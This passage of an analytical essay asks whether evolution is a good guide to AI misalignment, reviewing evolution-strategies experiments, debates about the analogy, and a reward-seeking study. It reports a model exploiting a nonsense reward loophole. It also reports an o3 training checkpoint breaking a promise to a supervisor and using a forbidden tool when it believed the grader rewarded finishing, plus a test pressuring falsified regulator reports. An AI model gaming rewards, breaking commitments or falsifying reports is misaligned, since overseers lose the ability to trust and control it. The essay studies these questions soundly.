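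Exact credit assignment can strengthen the wrong motive. If a model tells the truth because it predicts that the user will check, the weights behind that prediction helped produce the good answer. They can therefore receive credit for it, and training may make the model better at predicting when users will check.

A defender of training can reply that developers have far more opportunities to separate the two motives than evolution had. Developers can write cases where an honest answer displeases the user, and reward honesty. If they find that a model takes some harmful action, they can add thousands of training examples that address it within days. Each case where the motives lead to different answers produces a gradient that can favor one over the other.

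This is an advantage over evolution, but it comes from the choice of cases, not from the precision of the gradients. It also requires raters who can recognize the honest answer. If they prefer confident mistakes, backpropagation will compute exactly how to change every weight to produce more of them.

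## Experiments that train models by evolution instead of gradients

If credit assignment shapes a model's traits, changing the optimizer should change those traits even when the model and task stay the same. Experimenters have been able to test this on large language models since 2025, when researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and MIT used evolution strategies (ES) to adjust every weight in models with billions of weights. They and others compared the results with GRPO's, which scores a model's answers against one another.

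GRPO and ES both get a single score for a whole answer, but GRPO uses backpropagation to work out how to change each weight, while ES tries random changes to all the weights at once. Comparing them therefore tests credit assignment across weights, but little else about natural selection. ES keeps one central model, usually a pretrained one, and changes its weights directly instead of changing a small genome that builds them.

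### The ES update

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this procedure:

1. Draw a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for every weight in the model. Multiply these numbers by a small constant σ, such as 0.001, and add them to the weights to make a variant.
2. Make 30 variants in this way and record the reward each one earns on the training questions.
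3. Turn each reward into a z-score by subtracting the average of all 30 and dividing by their standard deviation. Variants that did better than average get positive z-scores, and the others get negative ones.
4. Multiply each variant's random numbers by its z-score and average the results over the variants. Multiply this average by a learning rate α and add it to the original weights.
5. Discard the variants and start again from the new model.

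With ε for a variant's random numbers, Z for its z-score and N for the number of variants, the whole update is

change in weights = α × (sum of Zε over the variants) / N

Suppose there are only two variants, with rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, so their z-scores are −1 and +1. If the random numbers for one weight were 0.8 in the first variant and −0.4 in the second, the average is (−0.8 − 0.4)/2 = −0.6. With α = 0.0005, the weight goes down by 0.0003. ES lowers the weight because the variant with the lower value did better, even if the weight had no effect on either score.

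The average in step 4 is the covariance between the rewards and the random numbers, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. ES therefore resembles the first term of the Price equation. But no variant has offspring of its own, because the next variants all descend from the same central model, so rival lineages never form.

### Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle

Qiu and colleagues first tested ES on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 25 from 3, 5 and 10 as 3 × 5 + 10. They trained each of seven models with ES, GRPO and an older reinforcement learning method called PPO, allowing each method the same number of attempts at training questions. ES did best on all seven. On average it raised accuracy by 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, went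 from 0.1% to 14.4% under ES but never got above 0.5% under the other methods.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, took the same ES code and got different results. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by no more than about four points. Both groups trained the same two models on Countdown:

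| Model | Experiment | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

For both models, the gap in GRPO's accuracy between the two laboratories was larger than the gap between GRPO and ES within either laboratory. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO code, training settings or testing method could be responsible. These experiments therefore can't establish which method learns better, and small differences in behaviour between the two methods could also come from the settings.

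*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ES and GRPO using the same amount of computation. GRPO improved accuracy on a single attempt more than ES did. When a model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one right answer, ES did better on average. GRPO models trained on school-level mathematics did worse than the untrained model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few ways of answering, so the model can lose solutions it used to find occasionally. In these experiments at least, the optimizer affected the range of a model's answers, though that is very different from affecting its drives.

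### Nonsense that earned a reward

The result most relevant to missed goals comes from a test in which Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. Each question came with a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" when the model was asked for a primary colour. The reward was highest when the model's answer had the same number of characters as the correct one, whatever the characters were, so three meaningless symbols would have received the same reward as "Red".

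GRPO sometimes found this loophole and produced nonsense symbols when the experimenters left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model or gave it a weight of only 0.01. Weights of 0.0167 and above prevented this. ES earned similar rewards without any such penalty and never produced the nonsense.

Qiu and colleagues list two ES settings with four runs each, or eight runs in total. If ES had a one-in-four chance of exploiting the loophole in each run, there would still be about a 10% chance that none of the eight runs would exploit it. The result is suggestive, but it covers one model and one rather artificial reward.

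Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO explores by choosing each token partly at random, which gives it many chances to hit on a symbol that earns a reward by accident, whereas ES randomly varies only the weights and then always takes the model's most probable token. The second is that ES rewards a group of similar models rather than a single one. Suppose a trick earns a reward of 1 but only 0.2 after small changes to the weights, while an honest solution earns 0.9 and still earns 0.85 after such changes. A method that scores only the exact model favours the trick, while ES favours the honest solution. Qiu and colleagues say they do not yet have direct evidence for their account.

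Natural selection might have the same preference, because offspring inherit slightly altered genomes and a trait that any small mutation ruins will not last. If so, models trained by gradients may be more prone than animals to fragile tricks. The simulated cheetah that ran normally when a small network generated its weights would fit this pattern. But the preference does not protect against robust tricks. For example, people's taste for sugar has survived many mutations and still leads them to eat junk food.

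ES can also be open to such tricks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used ES to train models to report whether they know the answer to a question. They warn that rewarding only accurate reports would encourage a model to answer every question wrongly on purpose and say that it does not know. This policy is simple enough that small changes to the weights might well leave it intact. Park and colleagues prevented it by giving one point for a correct answer and another for an accurate report, so a model gained nothing by answering wrongly.

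### How far the weights move

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) examined what the two methods do inside a network in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, with 200 examples for each. They turned off GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model so that the penalty could not explain any difference between the methods.

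After 100 steps on a single task, ES was slightly ahead of GRPO on Countdown (75.1% against 74.5%) and reading comprehension, further ahead on mathematics, and behind on chemistry (68.1% against 74.9%). ES used about 3.7 times as much computation. With 300 steps and 11 times the computation, ES was ahead on all four tasks.

ES and GRPO changed the weights very differently. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on all four tasks in turn and measured the straight-line distance between its weights and the original ones, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. ES moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO. Under GRPO, 88% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001, compared with less than 4% under ES. The two methods also moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions.

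A short calculation explains the distance ES covers:

1. Take a weight that has no effect on the reward. Its random number in each variant has variance 1 and is unrelated to the variant's z-score, which also has variance 1. Their product therefore has variance 1 too.
2. Averaging the products over N variants divides the variance by N, and multiplying by α multiplies it by α². One step therefore moves the weight with variance α²/N.
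3. The steps are independent, so their variances add up to α²T/N after T steps.
4. The squared distance is the sum over all d weights:

squared distance = α²dT/N

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and a model with 4.022 billion weights. The formula then gives:

| ES steps so far | Distance from the formula | Measured distance, ES | Measured distance, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
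| 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula matches the measurements to within 1%, even though nobody fitted it to them. This is partly expected, because z-scores have the same spread whatever the rewards are, which nearly fixes the length of each step. A model trained on meaningless random rewards would have moved about as far. The measurements do test whether the steps accumulate independently, since the distance would have been well below the prediction if the task had kept pulling most of the weights back. Over longer runs of 500 steps, the squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than the formula predicts in this model and 2.4% faster in a Llama model.

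A typical weight moved by only about 0.0014 in the first 100 steps, but the total distance is large because there are billions of weights. Most of this movement makes little difference to the task. Hoy and colleagues confirmed this by mixing the weights of the ES and GRPO models in different proportions. None of the mixtures showed a large drop in accuracy, and some did better than either original. The mixtures should have done badly if the two models were separate solutions with worse networks in between. Two models can therefore do a task about equally well even when their weights are far apart.

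### Drift and forgetting

The weights wander much like gene variants under neutral genetic drift, which affects variants that make no difference to fitness. In both cases, the likely change grows over time and is smaller in a larger population. Kucharavy and colleagues had already compared the noise from a limited population in their algorithm to neutral drift.

A weight can drift indefinitely, though, whereas a gene variant stops drifting once it has disappeared or spread to the whole population. When differences in reward reflect real differences in performance between model variants, a useless weight's movement is also more like genetic hitchhiking than drift, because the weight moves according to the score of the whole model it was in.

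A change that is neutral for the training task can still affect other abilities. Fish that live in dark caves have often lost their eyes, partly because mutations that damage eyes do little harm there. Abdi and colleagues found something similar in a model they trained on Countdown and also tested on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday description. Under ES, the model's Countdown performance was near its peak after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag score kept falling as training went on, to about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady.

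Hoy and colleagues got more mixed results. After the four tasks, the ES model's score on a test of general knowledge had dropped from 77.5% to 73.8%, and the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Hoy and colleagues also measured how much each round of training changed the model's probabilities for answers to the other tasks. With ES, this drift averaged 0.53 times the change on the task in training, compared with 0.23 times with GRPO. They did only three runs, and the ES figure had a standard deviation of 0.41, so it is very uncertain.

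Ba and colleagues doubt that the distance itself causes forgetting. They found that only a small share of the changes, mostly the larger ones, improved performance on the task, and that with suitable settings the model kept most of its other abilities. They blame overfitting to small training sets. Abdi and colleagues used only 200 examples per task, as did Hoy and colleagues, who nevertheless saw no overfitting when they trained on one task at a time. Their model forgot earlier tasks much more with 300 steps per task than with 100, so the number of steps clearly matters.

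None of these experiments measured honesty or flattery, but if the forgetting extends to a model's character, a developer who used ES to improve a model's arithmetic might weaken its honesty without rewarding dishonesty. ES could equally weaken a habit of flattery. GRPO changes far fewer weights, so its side effects on other behaviours should depend more on whether they share the weights that matter for the task.

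### Why thirty variants are enough

Thirty random trials give almost no information about the gradient of a model with billions of weights. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, estimate that evolution strategies (ES) move a 7-billion-parameter model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. The model can still learn because averaging the variants affects the useful and irrelevant parts of the step differently.

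If the reward rises steadily along the useful direction and the experimenter can measure it exactly, the useful part of a step has an average length of α, however many variants are used. The useless part has a length of about α√(d/N), so more variants make it shorter. It lowers the reward only where the reward curves downwards. Dailey and colleagues estimate the expected loss of reward at α²/(2N) times the curvature summed over all directions. Most directions in a pretrained model are nearly flat, so this loss soon becomes small as variants are added. On a Sudoku task, the improvement per step levelled off at about 30 variants.

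This leads to the paradox in the paper's title. Partway through training, nearly all the variants were worse than the central model, yet the central model kept improving. An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the model solves 80% of puzzles, and random changes of the size ES tries lower every variant's score by about 10 points. Variants that happened to move in the useful direction lose only 9 points, and those that moved the opposite way lose 11. All of them are worse than the original, but ES can still use their z-scores to find the useful direction. With 30 variants and α equal to half of σ, as in the Sudoku experiment, the averaged step goes half as far in that direction as one of the better variants did, so the model gains 0.5 points. The step's total length is only about 9% of a variant's. Since the damage grows with the square of the length, it reduces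 the score by less than 0.1 points, and the new model solves about 80.4%.

When Dailey and colleagues made the random changes small enough for some variants to beat the central model, training went more slowly. The differences between variants became so small that they were hard to distinguish from irregularities in the reward. Moving the central model a normal step toward only the best of the 30 variants also worked, but not as well as averaging.

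Unlike natural selection, evolution strategies (ES) build the average of a population as an actual model and continue from it. A population of animals also has an average genome, but usually no animal has it, because every animal carries its own mutations. Sexual reproduction comes closer to this averaging than cloning does, because recombination mixes the parents' genes.

The paradox also appears without pretraining. Dailey and colleagues found it when they trained a 60,000-parameter network from random weights to recognize handwritten digits, using 16 variants.

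*Hyper-ES* (2026) uses the same geometry to argue the opposite, that ES becomes ineffective and unstable in large language models because random directions are almost perpendicular to the useful one. It recommends searching far fewer directions. The argument about angles is correct, but the runs by Dailey and colleagues show that a model can improve with nearly perpendicular steps. It is less clear whether it can do so without damaging abilities outside the training task.

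### Random search

A cruder method tries random weights, without adjusting them, and keeps whichever ones work. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks found by random search can generalize about as well as networks trained by SGD. We would expect this if random weights tend to produce simple functions, as Mingard and colleagues later found in small networks. The more of a network's behaviour comes from a bias like this, the less the search method matters.

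Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made many variants of large pretrained models by randomly changing their weights by small amounts, kept the variants that did best on a task and combined their answers by voting. The results were competitive with PPO, GRPO and ES. Variants that improved on the original were common around large, well-trained models but extremely rare around small ones, where training still needed a structured method such as gradient descent.

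How well this works varies by model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar search around 18 models, with 300 random variants at each of several noise levels. The experimenters kept the 20 variants that did best on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on a second set. For 12 of the models, some of the chosen variants still beat the original, but on average only a fifth of the chosen variants did.

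Voting may explain much of the benefit. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights alone and added random amounts to the model's scores for possible next tokens. Selecting and voting among these versions did at least as well as changing all the weights on most reasoning tasks, so the gains do not prove that better models lie all around the original. Pretraining by gradient descent had also produced the original model, so random search was only choosing among slight variations of it.

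### Agents that evolved without a reward

None of the studies of ES or random search measured self-preservation or dominance, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of those traits between models trained by evolution and models trained by gradients. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes the closest experiment. Small networks evolved through births and deaths in a simulated world of up to about a million squares, with populations that reached more than 60,000 agents.

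Each agent has a network of 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, with random weights in the first generation. Agents have to collect water, energy and a building material called biomass, and they die if their health runs out. An agent with enough biomass can produce a child, whose weights are the parent's plus small random changes. There is no reward, and no agent learns during its life. Aaron Walsman, who led the work, says in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that agents change only through mutation.

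In one world, early agents wandered onto dry land and died of thirst, leaving their biomass there. Agents with a compass later evolved to walk inland, eat the biomass and return to the water. This happened in all four runs in each of the three largest worlds. In smaller worlds, the population was more likely to die out before this behavior evolved.

In another world, the agents could also attack. An attack killed every agent in the nine squares in front of the attacker, and the victims' supplies fell to the ground, where the attacker could eat them. Agents that could see their surroundings attacked fairly rarely, but about 75% of their attacks succeeded. Blind agents attacked more often and were usually less accurate. They sometimes had high success rates too, in some cases because they had crowded together.

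Killing therefore evolved although nobody rewarded it, as the population argument predicts when resources are limited and victims are edible. But the researchers had built in an attack action and made it benefit the attacker. The behaviour is also closer to hunting than to dominance, since the agents have no memory and could not have formed a hierarchy based on past fights.

The grid world restores some features of natural selection that ES lacks, but not all of them:

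| Feature | GRPO on a language model | ES on a language model | The grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | One model | One central model and temporary variants | Thousands of rivals |
| Starting point | Pretrained weights | Usually pretrained weights | Random weights |
| Learning within a lifetime | In context only | In context only | None |
| Genome smaller than the network | No | No | No |
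| What determines the next weights | A slope for each weight | An average of random changes | Which agents have children |

Bejjani and colleagues did not compare their evolved agents with gradient-trained ones. They mention Neural MMO, an earlier simulated world in which reinforcement learning trains agents to survive, but it held at most 128 agents at a time and had no inheritance between generations. A proper comparison would put the same networks in the same world and train some of them by gradients, one group with a reward for leaving descendants and another with a reward for something unrelated, such as exploring the map. If the agents rewarded for descendants hunted as much as the evolved ones and the explorers did not, the objective would explain hunting better than the optimizer would. If the explorers hunted too, hunting would probably be useful for other goals, as Hinton expects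 survival to be.

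## Whether the differences defeat the inference

People who predict drives such as self-preservation in AI still rely on an analogy with animals, because no experiment has compared these drives in evolved and gradient-trained models. How much the four differences weaken that analogy depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

### Three strengths of claim

| Claim | What training has to share with evolution |
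|---|---|
| Possibility: an optimized system can end up with goals other than the one it was optimized for | Only that both are optimization processes |
| Likelihood: AI systems will probably end up that way | Whatever made it happen in evolution, acting about as strongly |
| Particular traits: AI systems will have certain evolved traits, such as a drive for dominance | The pressures and starting materials that produced each trait |

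One example establishes the possibility claim, so none of the four differences can refute it, but we can't infer from one example how often the outcome occurs.

Supporting the likelihood claim requires something closer to a frequency, and evolution provides few cases to count. Squirrels do not pursue genetic fitness, but they could not have understood it, so their behavior is weak evidence about a system that can understand its target. Humans are the only evolved species that can understand genetic fitness, so the relevant sample is one species, and no human had the concept before the twentieth century.

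Claims about particular traits need the most similarity between the two processes, and sometimes even an identical process would not be enough. In the supplement on AIs and evolved species, If Anyone Builds It says that a second run of evolution from around the jellyfish stage would almost certainly not produce human values again. That is plausible for friendship, which many animals lack, but much less so for self-preservation, since almost any second run would produce animals that avoid being eaten. A trait that evolved in nearly every lineage probably depends on few conditions, so it is easier to transfer to AIs than one that appeared in a few primates, if training meets those conditions.

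### When the cause is known and absent

Pope argues for a general principle that if we understand the mechanism behind something that happened in evolution, and that mechanism does not operate in AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. He states this principle when discussing the human leap in abilities, and he takes the same view of people's indifference to genetic fitness, which he attributes to evolution's two levels.

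He illustrates the principle with an imaginary carmaker called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Other carmakers investigate and find that insane space clowns run the company and have fitted landmines as hubcaps. The others can learn almost nothing about their own cars from this. A carmaker who studied the wreckage without understanding the cause might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

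The principle is sound when the known cause explains the whole effect. But suppose EVO-Inc.'s cars also had the same fuel tanks as everyone else's, and investigators could not tell whether a tank or a landmine had exploded first. The explosions would then be some evidence about other cars. Human indifference to fitness is more like this second case, because it has four causes and nobody knows how much each one contributed. The genome was too small and too indirect to specify fitness as a goal, ancestral humans had no concept of fitness for selection to act on, and simple rewards evolved long before planning did. Selection also acted on what people did, whatever their reasons, and this is the only one of the four causes that training shares.

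If we fully understood the mechanism that produced a trait in animals and found the same mechanism in AI training, we could predict the trait without evidence from animals. The comparison is useful only while we are unsure which feature of evolution produced the trait.

One way to test whether an example carries any evidence is to imagine the opposite result. Suppose people had cared about their genetic fitness above all else and had refused contraception as soon as they understood what it did. Many people would have found this encouraging about AI. If that result would have been good news, the actual result must be at least slightly bad news.

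### A worked example

Invented figures make the size of the discount easier to see. Before considering evolution, Ana believes there is a 30% chance that a future AI system will have goals its developers did not intend. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that training shares the mechanism that made people indifferent to fitness.

If the mechanism is shared, she expects human indifference to be three times as likely where AI will miss its target as where it will not, say 90% against 30%. This ratio of 3 is called a likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. If the mechanism is not shared, human indifference has the same 30% chance either way, so the ratio is 1 and the observation favours neither. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, her beliefs come to this:

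| Mechanism | AI's goals | Worlds | Worlds where humans are indifferent to fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Unintended | 60 | 54 |
| Shared | Intended | 140 | 42 |
| Not shared | Unintended | 240 | 72 |
| Not shared | Intended | 560 | 168 |

AI has unintended goals in 126 of the 336 worlds where humans are indifferent to fitness, or 37.5%. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and multiplying Ana's starting odds of 3 to 7 by 1.4 gives odds of 0.6 to 1, which is also 37.5%.

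The human example therefore raises her estimate by 7.5 points. If she were certain that the mechanism was shared, her estimate would rise to about 56%. If she put the chance of sharing at 5%, it would rise to 32%. It would stay at 30% only if she put that chance at zero, as Pope does. A disanalogy can weaken the evidence to varying degrees, but it removes all of it only for someone who is sure that nothing relevant is shared.

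Ana's 20% has to be her estimate before she counts the human example, because the example makes a shared mechanism slightly more likely. If 20% is her estimate after counting it, the answer is about 35%. She also should not lower the figure for every difference she hears about. Gradient descent trains a single model, which should make her doubt that training shares the cause of male rivalry, but this should not change her estimate for a mechanism that never depended on rivals.

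### Two characters who disagree about the details

The reply most opposed to Pope's is that the details of the two processes do not matter. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue by Zack Davis, a pessimist called Doomimir grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences affect the lessons he draws. People on AI forums often argue the same. They say that sex, junk DNA and genetic hitchhiking occur only in evolution, but that both processes favour systems that score well, and such systems need not want what the score was meant to measure.

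This is the earlier point about tied motives, stated without biology. Motives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score, so a good score does not show that a system has the intended motive.

Doomimir's opponent, Simplicia, accepts all of this. She agrees that someone who presses a reward button whenever an AI does something good may get an AI that values button presses. But she disputes that the outcome must then be either bad or unknowable. She thinks people can work out which training produces which motives, and choose their training accordingly.

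Doomimir and Simplicia argue over two failures of selective breeding. When people selected insects for small subpopulations, the insects ate larvae instead of restraining their breeding. When people selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Doomimir takes these cases as proof that selection does not deliver what the breeder wants. Simplicia answers that a breeder who had thought carefully about the selection pressure could have predicted the bullying.

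She has the better argument about the hens. A hen can become the top layer in her coop by laying more eggs or by stopping the others from laying, as a hawk gains from what it takes from doves. A breeder who compared the total output of whole coops would have given bullies no advantage. We can see this from a clear account of what the score rewards, without a theory of how hens think. Developers can also ask what the score in a training run rewards, though this is harder to answer when the score comes from people's approval of a million answers.

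Simplicia also questions what evolution's target was. We normally say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, although he could also say he breeds them for fitness, since the cows he picks are the ones that reproduce. By the same standard, natural selection trained people to find mates, hunt, gather, make allies and avoid disease, and they do want roughly those things. On this description, natural selection was fairly successful. Doomimir can reply that a list of things that used to raise fitness is a list of proxies, which was his original complaint. Both descriptions fit the biology, but for AI it matters which one resembles a developer's aim. A developer who wants honest answers even in situations nobody tested wants more than a set of behaviours that used to score well.

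Her main argument about training is that it gives much more guidance than natural selection did. Natural selection depends only on which gene variants spread, so the motives it produced depended on many accidents of the ancestral environment. Developers can give a model billions of examples of the right output, and she expects the simplest function that fits them all to be close to what they wanted. She cites a network trained to add numbers in modular arithmetic, where they wrap round like hours on a clock. Researchers looked inside and found that it had learned a real method for adding them. Doomimir replies that this is a fact about arithmetic and one kind of search, and that a chatbot seems helpful because training optimized it for seeming helpful.

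Training on many examples narrows down a model's behaviour more than selection by number of offspring narrows down an organism's, but it narrows down the model's motives only where different motives would lead to different answers.

Simplicia also thinks that aliens who had studied ancestral humans could have predicted that civilized humans would care about sex, sugar and fun, a point Doomimir never really answers. If so, a motive that the score does not determine can still be predicted from other facts about the process, including the size of the genome, the rewards that were already in place and the order in which abilities evolved. These details do not affect the claim that a trained system *might* have the wrong motive. They matter a great deal to how likely that is and which motive it would be, because the score does not determine either.

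### Whether the abstract argument needs evolution

A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* thinks the abstract argument stands without any mention of evolution, and that evolution is just one piece of evidence for it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out a version that doesn't rely on evolution. In this account, a pattern of thinking gains influence over an AI model through the reward earned by the behaviour it causes. Which patterns gain influence also depends on how likely training was to produce each one in the first place. One can apply the account to a coding agent by drawing a diagram of what the agent's reward depends on, without referring to animals.

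*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two well-known examples from neural networks themselves. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of going to the coin. A network that was supposed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays learned to recognize which hospital had taken the picture. Gradient-based training produced both behaviors, so none of the four differences applies to them. Someone arguing only for the possibility claim can therefore use these examples instead of evolution.

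Evolution still offered evidence that the coin and the X-rays did not, because humans can understand genetic fitness and still not care about it. The agent that ran right had no idea what its designers wanted, so it may have failed out of ignorance. Doomimir returns to evolution for a similar reason, which is that it is the only case he knows in which one optimization process produced a general intelligence. For a long time, evolution was the best available evidence about systems that understand their target. Language models that can describe what their developers want are now a second, more direct source.

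### The charge of inconsistency

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on evolution to predict that AI systems will have unintended goals. But they respond to the suggestion that AI might become kind or honest, as humans did, by listing ways training differs from evolution. They can seem to accept the comparison only when it predicts a bad outcome.

Their best defence is that doubting a specific outcome requires less similarity between the two processes than predicting it does. Suppose human kindness depended on five conditions, such as a small genome and a need for allies, and that each has an even chance of holding in AI training, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is about 3%. Someone who predicts kindness from the human example has to argue that all five hold, while someone who doubts it needs to question only one or two. They base their prediction of unintended goals on a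 single broad similarity, which is that both processes blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behaviour.

This shows that they aren't plainly inconsistent, but it doesn't prove as much as they need, for two reasons. First, it applies only to kindness that arises the way it did in humans. A particular card has a one in 52 chance of being on top of a shuffled pack, but that doesn't matter if somebody is looking through the pack for it. Developers are looking for honesty and kindness, though they may not find them. Doomimir argues that a good future might require getting 100 bits of information into an AI's goals, so that only about one possibility in 10³⁰ would do. But by the rough estimate for Llama 3, training can store tens of thousands of bits from every batch, which is more than enough. The dispute is over whether any of those bits distinguish the intended motive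 from others that earn the same score.

The other reason is that one of the differences weakens the case for both of their conclusions. They say that a small genome made real friendship the easy solution, and that a large network does not need it. But the small genome is also a good explanation of why evolution could not make people want genetic fitness. If training has no such bottleneck, the human example gives less reason to expect either kindness or unintended goals. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the scoring of behaviour would have led to unintended goals even with a larger genome. That may be right, but the human example cannot confirm it, because it does not show how evolution would have gone under other conditions.

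Optimists should face the same test. Simplicia dismisses evolution as a field unrelated to AI, but a few lines later she argues from dog breeding. If people bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, she would expect the dogs to stay more or less loyal even as they became cleverer than us. This inference from selection to AI also needs a feature that breeding and training share. Zador and LeCun remove one reason to expect AI to seek power, but this leaves them with their starting estimate and does not give them a reason to expect obedience.

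Pope avoids the problem by comparing AI training to learning within a human lifetime, which he considers much more informative about AI than evolution is. Someone using this comparison might infer that a model will come to care about its users, as children come to care about their parents. They would have to show that training has whatever makes children care, which may include an inborn pleasure in company and years of dependence on the same few adults.

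Optimists can also use the five-condition calculation, because a primate's craving for status had many causes too and is just as unlikely to recur by accident. The more specific a prediction is, the harder it is to support, whether it is good or bad news. For example, "some way of gaining influence that the developers did not want" is a much broader prediction than "dominance as in chimpanzees", and "some dependable habit of cooperation" is broader than "human friendship".

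### Four traits against the four differences

The table shows what each difference does to the inference from evolved organisms. It does not show how likely the trait is overall.

| Trait | Population or single model | Selecting learners or adjusting the model | Small genome | Credit assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Weakens it: no network has to outlive rivals in a training run, though companies do choose among released models | Weakens it: hunger and pain are rewards only if developers make them so | Weakens the case for one broad drive, since a network has room for many narrow responses | Weakens it where training corrects every step, but less for long tasks that a model can finish only if it keeps running |
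| Dominance | Blocks the usual explanation, except in self-play where the reward counts one side's gains | Weakens it: no inborn reward for status | Little effect: peaceful and violent mammals have genomes of similar size | Weakens it where training corrects every step, but less if extra control helps in many long tasks |
| Honesty | Weakens it: no allies or reputation to lose | Weakens it: no inborn social rewards, though developers can reward honesty itself | Weakens it, but networks have a bias towards simple solutions too | Mixed: training can reward each honest answer, and also each lie that raters miss |
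| Mismatched goals | No effect: the argument never needed rivals | Weakens the human example, because no brain received fitness as a reward | Weakens the human example, because genes could not specify fitness | Little effect where two motives give the same answers |

The difference in the first column removes much of the support for predicting dominance and honesty in AI, because both traits depended on other animals. It doesn't affect the prediction of mismatched goals, but the differences in the next two columns, which critics of Yudkowsky and Soares rely on most, weaken that prediction considerably.

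The table doesn't cover traits a model picks up from human writing, which contains examples of all four, or things a capable agent might do as a means to some other end. A model could become dominant in either way even if every cell in the row for dominance read "blocks".

### Direct evidence on reward-seeking

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that even a good analogy matters less once there is direct evidence. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for forecasting the next war. It would be absurd to rely on that figure for a war already under way, when even poor reports from the front are better evidence. The essay accepts that broad analogies may have been the best guide in 2005, but people can now study how trained systems behave in new situations.

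Research on reward-seeking comes closest to a direct test of mismatched goals. Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader (whatever process scores the model) will reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A game-playing boat that circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward. A model that could cheat on a programming test but decides not to because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it, and it behaves just as the developers wanted.

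That is also why reward-seeking is hard to detect. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round the problem by changing what a model believed about its grader:

1. They wrote documents in the style of news articles and textbooks, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
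3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

If a model ignores the grader, the two copies should not differ in the grader's favour. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found it could not finish the job without that tool. The researchers tested two stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The percentages measure how often the model broke its promise.

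| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the later stage, whether the model kept its word depended mostly on what it believed would score well. The same trend appeared when the grader's supposed preference was a trivial point of programming style. As a control, the researchers set other authorities against one another, such as users against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Those gaps stayed fairly flat, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the effect on honesty also appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports for a regulator.

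This supports the abstract argument, because good behaviour in training did not reveal the motive behind it. But it fits the human example only if genetic fitness corresponds to what developers intend. Reward is then a proxy, like sweetness, and the model has learned to pursue the proxy, much as people did. If fitness corresponds to reward instead, a reward-seeker is like a person who cares about genetic fitness for its own sake, and evolution did not produce such people. Models may be able to aim at reward itself because they have read a great deal about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, whereas ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Someone who reasoned only from people's indifference to fitness might not have expected a model to aim at its own score.

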